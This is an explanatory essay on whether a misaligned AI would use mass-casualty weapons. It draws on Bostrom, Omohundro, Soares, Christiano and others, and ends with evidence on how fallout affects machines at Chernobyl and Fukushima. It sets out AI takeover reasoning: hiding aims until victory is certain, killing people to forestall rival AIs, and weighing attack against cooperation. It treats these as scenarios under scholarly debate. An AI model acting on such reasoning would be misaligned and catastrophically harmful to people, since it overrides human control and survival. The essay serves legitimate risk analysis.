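# Would a misaligned AI use mass-casualty weapons? The argument from instrumental reasoning and the case against fallout

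## The question and the ideas it rests on

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. The worry that such a system might escape human control is about as old as computing; Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Some of the more recent discussion is about whether a misaligned AI would have any use for mass-casualty weapons, meaning nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons able to kill very large numbers of people. Some writers argue that a capable AI would remove the people who stood in its way, using as few resources as it could. They infer that it would avoid spreading radioactive contamination, because contamination comes with the destruction of things the AI could use. Critics reply that this reasoning assumes a planner that no existing AI system resembles and that developers may never build.

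This dispute mixes three questions: whether a misaligned AI would have reason to end human control, whether it would choose to do so by killing people, and whether it would avoid methods that damage land and machines. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. An AI might want to remove people as an obstacle but find it easier to buy their cooperation than to fight them. An AI that did kill might be indifferent to land and machines because nothing it wanted required them. And an AI that valued working machinery very highly might avoid war altogether because the fighting could destroy that machinery.

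### Misalignment and instrumental reasoning

Misalignment can arise by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

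The report uses "misaligned" for any tendency to behave against the intentions of developers, users or society. A chatbot that produces threats nobody wanted is misaligned in this sense. The argument about weapons also requires the system to have aims that are lasting and consistent enough to plan around.

Most of the vocabulary for such aims comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. People file tax returns, for example, to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they care about. Instrumental reasoning means choosing an action because it serves some further goal.

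Bostrom defends two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might, for example, have no goal except counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis is that such a machine is possible, which leaves open how likely it is. But it does mean we can't assume that a system would come to share human values just by being intelligent enough.

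The instrumental convergence thesis matters more for weapons. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom lists five of these: continued existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would get more digits with more computers, and none once switched off. It would therefore have some reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself, even though its goal has nothing to do with people. Whether that reason is strong enough to make it act against people is a separate question, and the case that it would kill usually starts there.

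Bostrom attaches qualifications that later discussion often drops. An agent without efficient technology for acquiring resources may not find the effort worthwhile. Other powerful agents complicate the picture in ways that he admits nobody fully understands. Above all, he warns that an observer could predict that an agent would pursue the convergent goals, but not the specific actions it would take to pursue them. Using a weapon, or choosing one weapon over another, is a specific action, so instrumental convergence alone cannot settle whether an agent would do it. A conclusion about fallout also needs premises about the weapons' drawbacks, the alternatives and the kind of agent involved.

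### The consequentialist planner

The extra premise about the agent is usually that it is a consequentialist planner, which means it compares whole courses of action by their expected results and takes the best, ruling no act out in advance. The term describes a way of making decisions, whereas consequentialism in ethics is the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. Yudkowsky, in *Consequentialist cognition*, describes the underlying ability as choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and preferring some outcomes to others. He notes that people assume this ability, often without noticing, whenever they infer what an agent will do from what it wants.

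A capable planner could still know little about the world, so Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds a condition he calls strategic awareness. A strategically aware system plans using models of the world good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power. It could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could. Carlsmith stresses that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

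On the standard view, the best plan is the one with the highest expected value, which decision theorists usually call expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10.

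| | Rain (60%) | No rain (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it. Now suppose taking the umbrella is worth 4, a soaking 2 and free hands 8. The walker still likes free hands best and a soaking least. But leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so the walker should leave it at home.

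The decision changed even though the order of preference stayed the same. Similarly, even if we knew for certain that an AI would prefer a world without human interference, we could not conclude that it would fight for one. That would depend on how much more it valued such a world, how likely it thought it was to win, and what it would lose if it failed.

Expected utility is a theory of how an agent ought to choose. It fails to predict how people do choose in many real situations, and not all philosophers accept it even as an ideal. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) lists infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as challenges to it. The phrase "ruling no act out in advance" is also a large assumption. Most people never calculate whether to poison a difficult neighbour, because the option does not occur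 to them or they dismiss it without weighing it. An AI system might or might not be like them in this respect, and much of the disagreement about weapons is over whether it would be.

### Weapons and clean methods

Mass-casualty weapons are roughly what diplomats call weapons of mass destruction. The United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined that category in 1948 to identify the weapons that fell outside its own work. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the commission included atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion, did not exist at the time, and in 1990 there was still no known production of them.

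"Weapons of mass destruction" is a legal and political category. The weapons in it work in quite different ways, and it excludes ordinary bombs and guns, which have also killed enormous numbers of people. The law also treats the weapons in the category differently. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of them, but the states that hold nuclear weapons have accepted no comparable ban on nuclear weapons. Whether an AI would use weapons of mass destruction is therefore several questions, and the argument about waste applies mainly to nuclear explosions.

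Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 text by the US Office of Technology Assessment, lists the effects of a nuclear explosion as blast, direct nuclear radiation, heat, an electromagnetic pulse and fallout. The blast wave knocks down structures. The heat burns people and starts fires, and blast damage can start more. The electromagnetic pulse is a burst of electrical and magnetic energy that can send damaging surges through electronic equipment. Fallout is radioactive material that settles on land and structures after the explosion. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), some of it comes down locally within a day, while finer particles spread around the globe. If smoke from the fires reaches the stratosphere, it can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the surface, though Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect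 Climate?* (2025) reports that scientists remain divided over the likely effect on climate. Blast, fire and the pulse can wreck machines directly. Fallout mainly endangers living things, and how much it would harm machines is a separate question. An argument that nuclear war would be wasteful for an AI may therefore be right about the blast and the pulse but prove little about fallout.

The alternative to waste is a clean method, meaning a way of ending human opposition that leaves land, machines and the power supply usable. "Clean" describes the state of the property afterwards and implies no moral approval. A clean method need not kill anyone. An AI could persuade people to stop objecting, pay them, or gain political control over the institutions that could resist. So even if an AI had good reason to avoid contamination, it would not follow that it would pick another weapon, since the same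 reason is consistent with never using force.

### Loss of control, mass death and extinction

Writers on AI risk often conflate three outcomes: the loss of control over AI systems, the death of a large part of humanity, and the death of everyone. Evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much of the existing work for never explaining what control is, which leaves it unclear what people would be losing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively hand over control as well as those in which AI systems actively undermine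 it. In the passive cases, there may be no struggle in which a weapon would be used. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, although it would probably leave people with a worse future than they could otherwise have had.

Takeover is a narrower idea, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt excludes power that AI systems acquire through payment or trade with humans, provided they largely keep their side of the deal. On that definition, an AI that gained dominance through honest payment or trade would have used a clean method but not carried out a takeover. Greenblatt counts extinction separately, and only if the takeover causes every human to be dead within 300 years. He thinks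 the seizure of power might itself kill most people, or almost no one. A failed attempt could also kill a great many people while leaving humans in control.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) similarly separates three claims in Carlsmith's argument, none of which refers to weapons. The claims are that some AI systems seek power, that their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, and that this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

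### What could count as evidence

There is no recorded case of an AI system trying to end human control with a mass-casualty weapon, and nobody could responsibly test whether one would. The nearest thing to direct evidence is research on the traits a system would need for the question to arise. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 such studies, covering eight properties that included self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers independently rated how well each study measured its property, how much of the property it covered, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

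Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability, and means that there are supporting results but they have serious weaknesses. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous properties could. The systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict also doesn't reflect what AI can do now. A more basic gap for the question of weapons is that the eight properties concern whether an AI might escape control or resist correction, not whether it would kill people or what it would try to keep intact if it did.

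That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence. Philosophical arguments and formal models of conflict can show what follows from assumptions about an agent, but not that any real system meets those assumptions. Scenario studies examine whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would choose to. Simulated crises record the choices of actual AI systems, though a language model playing a head of state in a game may behave differently from one with real power. Observations of how current systems treat obstacles come closer to real conduct, but the stakes are far lower. Experts have also estimated how likely the outcome is, but they have mostly read the same arguments, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm those arguments.

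## Why an AI indifferent to people might kill them

The philosophical argument starts from goals that look harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with such a goal could still do serious harm unless its designers took care to prevent it. He used the word "drives" for tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system would have "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting itself and acquiring resources, and later writers built on them to explain why an AI might kill people it had nothing against.

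### From harmless goals to harm

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave in 2008, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. Like Bostrom's AI that wants only digits of pi, the robot would have reason to resist being switched off and to acquire more resources, by theft if necessary. Its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who gets hurt. Omohundro compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

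The example works only if the robot pursues its goal consistently, and Omohundro argues that advanced systems would come to do so. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without being better off by her own standards. Other people could also offer her bets that she would accept and be certain to lose. An AI able to modify itself would look for weaknesses like this and remove them if the repair didn't take too many resources, until it behaved roughly like an agent that maximizes expected utility. Bostrom is more cautious. He points out that an agent that refuses to bet, or doesn't expect to meet a clever exploiter, loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

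Bostrom argues, though, that even a very modest goal might not limit the resources an AI takes. After making 32 paperclips, an AI that wanted nothing else could use more resources to check and recheck the count. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the AI loses nothing by acquiring resources and has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop. Similarly, an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use everything outside that region to defend it.

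Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats to an AI calculating digits of pi, and certainly are physical resources. In some situations the AI might get the most digits by promoting human welfare, and it would then do so. But it would turn to destroying humanity as soon as it expected that to yield more digits. Good behaviour that rests on such a calculation is therefore weak evidence of what the AI would do in new circumstances. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts more weight on a further premise, that the first superintelligent system might get far enough ahead of everyone else to impose its aims on them.

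The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A later summary of his views on the economics site Econlib (2016) frames this as an opportunity cost. If an AI that wants paperclips leaves a person alive, it goes without the paperclips it could have made from the same matter.

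People often quote Yudkowsky's remark about atoms without its context. He was describing an AI that already had the technology to rearrange matter throughout the solar system, and he noted that it would not need robot armies or blackmail. Such an AI would have little use for weapons either. The remark describes a motive for killing, but it applies most directly to an AI that people could no longer oppose.

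In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the earlier arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to formalize them. Even if the reasoning is sound, it shows only that an AI could gain something from killing people, not how much it could gain.

### Resources, side effects and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives several separate reasons to expect an AI indifferent to people to destroy all life on Earth. He is responding to the objection that such an AI might simply leave people alone.

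One reason an AI indifferent to people might kill them is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years. The AI could use that energy to think, design or expand faster. A faster start would let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. The sun has vastly more energy than the biosphere, but the AI can use both, so Soares thinks the relevant question is whether living things contain more energy than it takes to extract it.

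An AI could also kill people without attacking them. If it surrounded the sun with machinery to capture the light, the Earth would freeze. More generally, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The remaining reason is that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which could rival the first even if humanity alone could not. Soares thinks that killing everyone would probably be easier than securing the first AI's infrastructure against any possible rival. He also thinks it would be easier than watching people closely enough to stop them from building one, since they would try to evade the surveillance.

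These reasons differ in how much intent they require. An AI that froze the Earth by surrounding the sun would not be trying to kill anyone, and its plan would work equally well if people somehow survived. An AI that used human bodies as material would be acting on people directly and knowingly, but only to get the material. Only an AI that feared a rival would have a reason to treat people as opponents.

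That difference affects whether the AI would need a weapon. An AI powerful enough to surround the sun could probably ignore human resistance. One that wanted to stop people from building a rival would have to deal with them, but a clean method that reliably stopped them would be enough. Soares argues that the AI would kill them because the alternatives would be harder. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. If the commenter is right, the risk of a rival gives a very powerful AI a reason to control people but only a weak reason to kill them.

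People could wipe out cows but haven't, and Soares argues that this is because we can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful to us. The number of horses fell sharply once cars arrived, and many of those left are alive because some people like horses. Similarly, trade would protect people only until the AI could turn their matter into a better trading partner. Affection would protect them for longer, but Soares thinks that nobody knows how to make an AI feel it, and that instilling even a little would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

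### How much killing people would gain

The most important reply came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments on Soares's post. He guessed that killing people could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

He reaches this conclusion by considering what the AI would lose by letting people live. Keeping the Earth habitable while industry expanded might delay the AI by about a month, which would lose it a tiny share of what it could eventually reach. Burning the biosphere would save even less time. He also thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

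If the gain is that small, almost any preference about people would outweigh it. Suppose an AI values the share of all reachable resources that it controls, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds an amount *k* if humanity survives. Killing everyone raises its share by a small amount *g*, so the AI does better by sparing people whenever *k* is greater than *g*. Christiano guesses that *g* is between one trillionth and one billionth. An AI that gave human survival one hundred-millionth of the weight it gave to all reachable resources would therefore spare people, because *k* would be at least ten times *g*. If the AI instead slightly preferred people dead, making *k* negative, that preference could easily matter more to it than anything it could make from their bodies.

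Christiano thinks preferences this weak are common. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and says people would willingly spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) estimates that an AI would give up about 0.000000045% of its income by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. This figure is within Christiano's range, but Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion. He compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault would refuse, even though he could easily afford it.

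The comparison does show that an AI would need a reason to make even a small sacrifice. Christiano assumes it would have one, because his argument gives the AI some weak preference about people. Arnault presumably spends much more than $77 on things he cares about only slightly. The two men largely agree about how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity, but they disagree about whether it would have any wish to do so.

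Soares replied to Christiano that his post concerns an AI that is completely indifferent to people. For such an AI, *k* in the example above would be exactly zero, and even a trillionth would be worth taking. He added a sentence to the start of the post to make this clearer. He also acknowledged that indifference is a separate premise, which anyone arguing that AI will probably kill everyone has to defend as well.

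Another commenter noted that even a completely indifferent AI could keep people alive because they were useful for trade or science, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. When an AI has so little to gain from killing people, a weak instrumental reason to spare them could be enough.

### Strong enough to fight, too weak to be safe

Christiano still thinks an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he thinks the cause is more likely to be something other than an indifferent AI acquiring resources.

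Christiano considers conflict among AI systems the most likely cause of such deaths. Expanding a few days sooner would make almost no difference to the total resources that AI systems could eventually obtain, but it could decide which of two competing AIs got the larger share. Under that pressure, an AI might take resources that people needed to live, or build so fast that it made the Earth uninhabitable. Christiano finds this kind of damage from rapid industrialization much more plausible than a frozen Earth. The deaths would again be a side effect, in this case of a war that people might not be fighting in.

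Soares doubts that such wars would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, sparing people would soon hardly hinder that AI, and the outcome would depend on whether it cared about them. If several AI systems stay evenly matched, even one that mildly preferred people to live might feel that sparing them would put it at too great a disadvantage. Another participant in the discussion thought that competing AI systems would probably still cooperate against humanity, and pointed out that colonial powers conquered other peoples while constantly fighting each other.

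Christiano's second cause is that a relatively weak AI might kill people to win. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or kill them because it couldn't be sure they were harmless while alive. He also lists preferences that have nothing to do with maximizing resources. An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept a short delay, or dislike people.

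The case of the weak AI has the clearest bearing on mass-casualty weapons, because it involves deliberate killing as a means to victory. How weak the AI would have to be is less obvious. One that was sure to lose would have little reason to attack. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes that the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how an AI's expected utility from cooperating compares with what it could expect from successful and failed aggression. If *p* is its chance of winning, attacking is better when

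*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of losing) > value of cooperating.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to an AI, losing 0 and cooperating 40. The AI should then attack only if it has more than a 40% chance of winning. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people could easily satisfy. Cooperation would then be worth more to the AI, so it would need a higher chance of winning before attacking made sense.

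A very powerful AI could be almost certain of winning a conflict with people, but it would gain little by killing them, because it could protect itself and get nearly everything it wanted while they were alive. Deliberate killing is therefore most plausible for an AI of intermediate power, which could have a real chance of winning but still have good reason to fear that people would shut it down, attack it or build a rival.

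In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent agent that had already won might avoid the weapons as well. Even with no rivals, it might be unsure that it would remain stable. It could then decide, as a world government might, against technologies that make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce, because they would make things worse if its rule broke down.

An AI might also avoid the dangerous middle stage by waiting. In the Econlib summary, Yudkowsky expects a misaligned AI to hide its aims until it is almost certain to win once it acts openly. By then it might be strong enough not to need to kill anyone, although Yudkowsky expects it to use people's atoms anyway. But while it waits, developers might retrain or replace it, or another AI might act first. It could also misjudge its strength, and one commenter on Soares's post thought it feasible that the first AI to try to cause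 human extinction would fail.

### Whether an AI would be slightly kind

If an AI is powerful enough to spare people while giving up little, the outcome depends on whether it has any preference about what happens to them. Christiano and Soares debated this at greater length in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring at least a little about what weaker beings want, just because those beings exist.

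Christiano's main evidence that an AI might have some kindness is that people do. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting weaker creatures, while his opponents seem confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. That would make AI systems a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know. He sees no good reason for such confidence. Kindness evolved in people without anyone intending it, so an AI might also be kind even though developers can't reliably control its goals. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, in settings that reward kindness to people.

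Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weaker beings, and that most of them would not give people a good life or even keep them alive. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive the results. He also questioned whether people are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into beings that understood friendship. An AI might likewise find something it would rather do for people than leave them as they are. Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary kindness, because most people who found that other creatures hated their help would try helping in a different way.

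Another participant raised a harder problem for Christiano. The participant loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of his own resources to end it, yet he would not be troubled by a future without chickens. Someone can want animals not to suffer without wanting there to be any. People also spend money on protecting animals, but far more on eating them. Likewise, a small amount of kindness in an AI would not save humanity if the AI had a stronger preference that conflicted with human survival.

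Someone else in the discussion asked why an AI that had picked up a trace of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trace of cruelty. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted. He disputed only the claim that it would not care at all. So his argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill people to use their atoms, but a much weaker reason to expect people to survive.

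Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, doubted that an AI's kindness would last even if it started out with some. As the AI thought harder about its values, it might decide that the people who happened to be alive mattered no more than other beings it could create, and that it preferred the others. One reply was that an AI with any kindness would foresee this change and steer its own development to prevent it. Bostrom's claim that agents have reason to preserve their final goals supports that reply, so the same instrumental reasoning that makes an AI dangerous might also protect whatever kindness it had. Habryka answered that although the change would horrify people, the AI might see each step as a better understanding of its own values and so have no reason to prevent it.

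The dispute is partly about where human kindness came from. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that it arose because people can often tell who really cares about them, so those who only pretend to care do less well. He allows that similar caring might be fairly easy to instil in an AI, which could then cooperate with people even if it didn't share their taste in art or humour.

Soares and Yudkowsky are more pessimistic in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way, and most would not lead to a good future for humanity. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they argue that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, the most likely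 result is that it consumes the Earth for resources, though they say the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty. Carlsmith, replying to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is less worried by alien motives, partly because he thinks developers don't need to build AI systems that pursue long-term consequences so single-mindedly.

Nobody has shown that an AI would be completely indifferent to people. That is a strong assumption, because by Christiano's figures a preference worth a billionth of the AI's resources could be enough to overturn the argument. But the kindness of one species, humans, is weak evidence about minds that developers make in a very different way. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep the people who exist and alter them to suit its own preferences, though he would not necessarily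 call that survival. He had said earlier that if an AI replaced people with an improved imitation of humanity, he would still count it as having killed them.

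## Why fallout might be wasteful for a machine

An AI that fought people and won would have to make do with whatever the fighting left. This is the basis for the claim that it would avoid nuclear war, and fallout in particular. The argument has four premises:

1. Whatever its final goal, a misaligned AI would want resources.
2. It runs on chips and electricity, and it needs factories to make more chips and to repair its machines.
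3. A nuclear war would wreck many power stations, factories and data centres.
4. Some other way of ending human opposition would leave them usable.

It follows that the AI has a reason to prefer the clean method, though stronger reasons could outweigh it. If the clean method were slower or more likely to fail, the AI might still do better by going to war. The fourth premise is the hardest to assess because it depends on what an AI more capable than any existing one could do.

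A full defence of this argument is hard to find in print. Omohundro and Bostrom supply the first premise. Shulman's formula for when an AI should attack is compatible with the third, because a war that destroyed what the AI stood to gain would lower the value of winning. Online, the argument comes up in criticism of the *Terminator* films, in which a machine starts a nuclear war before it has the factories to replace what the war destroys. Soares and Yudkowsky's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online companion to the chapter "We'd Lose" in their book, introduces the questions of whether people could counter or contain a superintelligent AI and what technologies it might develop. Those questions concern who would win, while the argument about waste assumes that the AI could win in more than one way and concerns which way it would choose.

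### How much the damage would matter

To an AI with very large ambitions, the loss of the world's factories might be a minor setback. Christiano used guesses about the value of time to argue that an AI would gain little by killing people, but the same guesses imply that it would lose little by wrecking the Earth. On his figures, a month's delay would reduce what an AI could eventually reach by at most about a billionth. If a nuclear war set it back by ten years, or 120 months, the reduction would be at most about 120 billionths, or roughly one part in eight million. An AI that cared only about how much it could eventually reach would accept that loss in return for a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of winning.

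The calculation works only if the AI is sure to survive the damage and rebuild. If the war might permanently cut off its electricity, the AI risks losing everything it could ever have had, and even a small chance of that is worth avoiding. Delay also matters more to an AI with rivals. An AI with a local goal, such as running one particular factory, would lose a great deal if a war destroyed the factory.

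The word "wasteful" therefore understates the strongest form of the argument. A mere dislike of waste would give an AI only a weak reason to avoid nuclear war, but it would have a strong reason if it could not replace what it destroyed, because the war might then destroy the AI as well.

### What contamination does to machines

The third premise is about nuclear war, but people often draw a conclusion from it about fallout. If power stations and factories can keep working in a contaminated area, the waste comes from the blast, fire and electromagnetic pulse, and from smoke that dims the light reaching solar panels. An AI would then have no particular reason to avoid contamination.

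The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 offers a partial test. It destroyed one of the station's four reactors, unit 4, and contaminated the buildings of the other three. According to the station's own account, *Post-accident operation and shutdown*, units 1 and 2 were still in working order when operators shut them down the next day. Unit 3, which had technical connections to unit 4, had stopped an hour and a half after the accident. Some of the worst contamination was on horizontal surfaces in the turbine hall, where material had come in through unit 4's ruined roof. On 20 May, radiation in the hall measured between 20 and 600 milliroentgens an hour. Even the lowest reading was about two thousand times the natural background of around 0.01.

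Workers cleaned the buildings, and unit 1 went back into service on 1 October, a little over five months after the accident. Unit 2 followed that November, and unit 3 in December 1987. The station generated 158.6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity between the accident and its closure in 2000, slightly more than the 150.2 billion it had generated before the accident. World Nuclear News' *Decommissioning at Chernobyl* (2007) reports that unit 2 stopped in 1991, unit 1 in 1996 and unit 3 in 2000, and that Ukraine had only recently replaced their output with two new reactors elsewhere. The president ordered the last unit closed because Ukraine had promised the G7 countries and the European Commission to close the station.

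So the machinery kept working for years despite heavy contamination, but it became expensive to run, and this seems to have been largely because the staff needed protection. At unit 3, Chornobyl NPP reports, workers removed equipment, pipes, ventilation ducts and cable routes that raised the radiation level. They also concreted the wall between units 3 and 4 and clad it in lead. Staff stopped working in rotation only in early 1988, once more barriers were up. The station still had 9,000 employees when it closed. Turbines do not need lead shielding, so much of this work might have been unnecessary if machines had done the maintenance.

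However, one accident in an otherwise intact country is a poor model of a nuclear war. The rest of the Soviet Union could send workers, parts and money, but after a war there might be no undamaged region left to send help. A turbine is also much less delicate than the chips an AI runs on.

### Where the robots failed

Electronics did badly nearer the wrecked reactor. There had been little need for radiation-resistant robots before 1986, and Hackaday's *The Many Robots That Ventured Into The Chernobyl NPP #4 Reactor* (2023) describes how engineers developed and deployed them in a rush, with poor results. Anderson's *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup* reports a talk to robotics scientists in Pittsburgh by Yuri Semiolenko, the official responsible for decontaminating the site. His teams had tried machines ranging from converted moon rovers to radio-controlled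 bulldozers, but radiation, moisture and debris stopped one after another, and the Soviet authorities sent in people. Semiolenko thought that American robots could have reduced the human toll. He blamed bureaucratic ineptness and the lack of an agreement between the two countries for keeping them out.

Some machines did better, but one of the most reliable used vacuum tubes and relays instead of newer electronics. An AI would almost certainly need the newer electronics.

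Decades later, robots had similar trouble at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant that an earthquake and tsunami wrecked in 2011. Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015) describes two snake-like robots that the plant's owner sent into one of the reactors. The first got stuck after about ten metres. The second completed its mission, but radiation damaged its camera and the owner abandoned it too. In February 2017 the owner had to pull a cleaning robot out of another reactor before it had finished because it had camera problems, most likely due to high radiation (Yamaguchi, 2017). Obstacles also ended other missions. The technology magazine CIO reports that a robot called Scorpion got stuck while measuring temperature and radiation, so its operators cut the cable and left it there.

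All these robots worked in or beside ruined reactors. Semiolenko put the radiation at the Chernobyl ruin at 1,000 rads an hour, well over a thousand times the highest reading in the turbine hall. The failures show that intense radiation can disable electronics, especially cameras. They are weak evidence about how fallout would affect a data centre far from any explosion, where radiation levels might be much lower.

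The objection is therefore mostly right that fallout is not what would make nuclear war wasteful for a machine. At Chernobyl, the main difficulty in running contaminated machines was protecting the people who worked on them. But contamination would keep robots as well as people out of some places, and nobody has tested a modern chip factory in a fallout zone.

### A weapon said to spare property

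The idea that a weapon might kill people and leave their property to the victor caused a political controversy in the 1970s. In June 1977 the *Washington Post* reported that the US government was about to produce the neutron bomb, a battlefield nuclear warhead designed to kill by radiation more than by blast and heat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017) recounts how the *New York Times* described a weapon that would kill people while preserving buildings and tanks, and how the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov thought it would appeal to people who "worry about property and hold life cheap". *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an April 1978 broadcast of the American news program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, mentions that Soviet propagandists called it "the ultimate capitalist weapon".

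This was misleading. As Air & Space Forces Magazine explains, the warhead would still have destroyed property, though less of it, and its purpose was not to capture buildings. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc's tank armies, so it planned to use nuclear weapons against an invasion if ordinary forces failed. Much of the destruction would have fallen on the countries NATO was defending, which made the threat hard to believe. American planners hoped that a less destructive warhead would make the threat credible again. The critics had a stronger argument when they said that less damage would make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

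President Jimmy Carter wanted the European allies to agree to take neutron warheads before he agreed to build them, and they wanted him to decide first. According to ADST, which collects diplomats' recollections, many NATO countries refused to host the weapons because they did not want to become Cold War hot spots. Negotiators had a compromise ready in March 1978, but Carter cancelled the meeting that was to announce it, and on 7 April he deferred production. President Ronald Reagan went ahead with production in 1981 and kept the warheads in storage in the United States. President George H. W. Bush later withdrew American battlefield nuclear weapons altogether.

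NATO planners wanted to limit the damage because it would fall on their own side. Air & Space Forces Magazine also quotes a CIA report from 2000 that attributed Soviet interest in less destructive warheads to fear that a future war might be fought on Russian soil. An AI that expected to control the whole Earth after a war would have a similar reason to limit damage everywhere.

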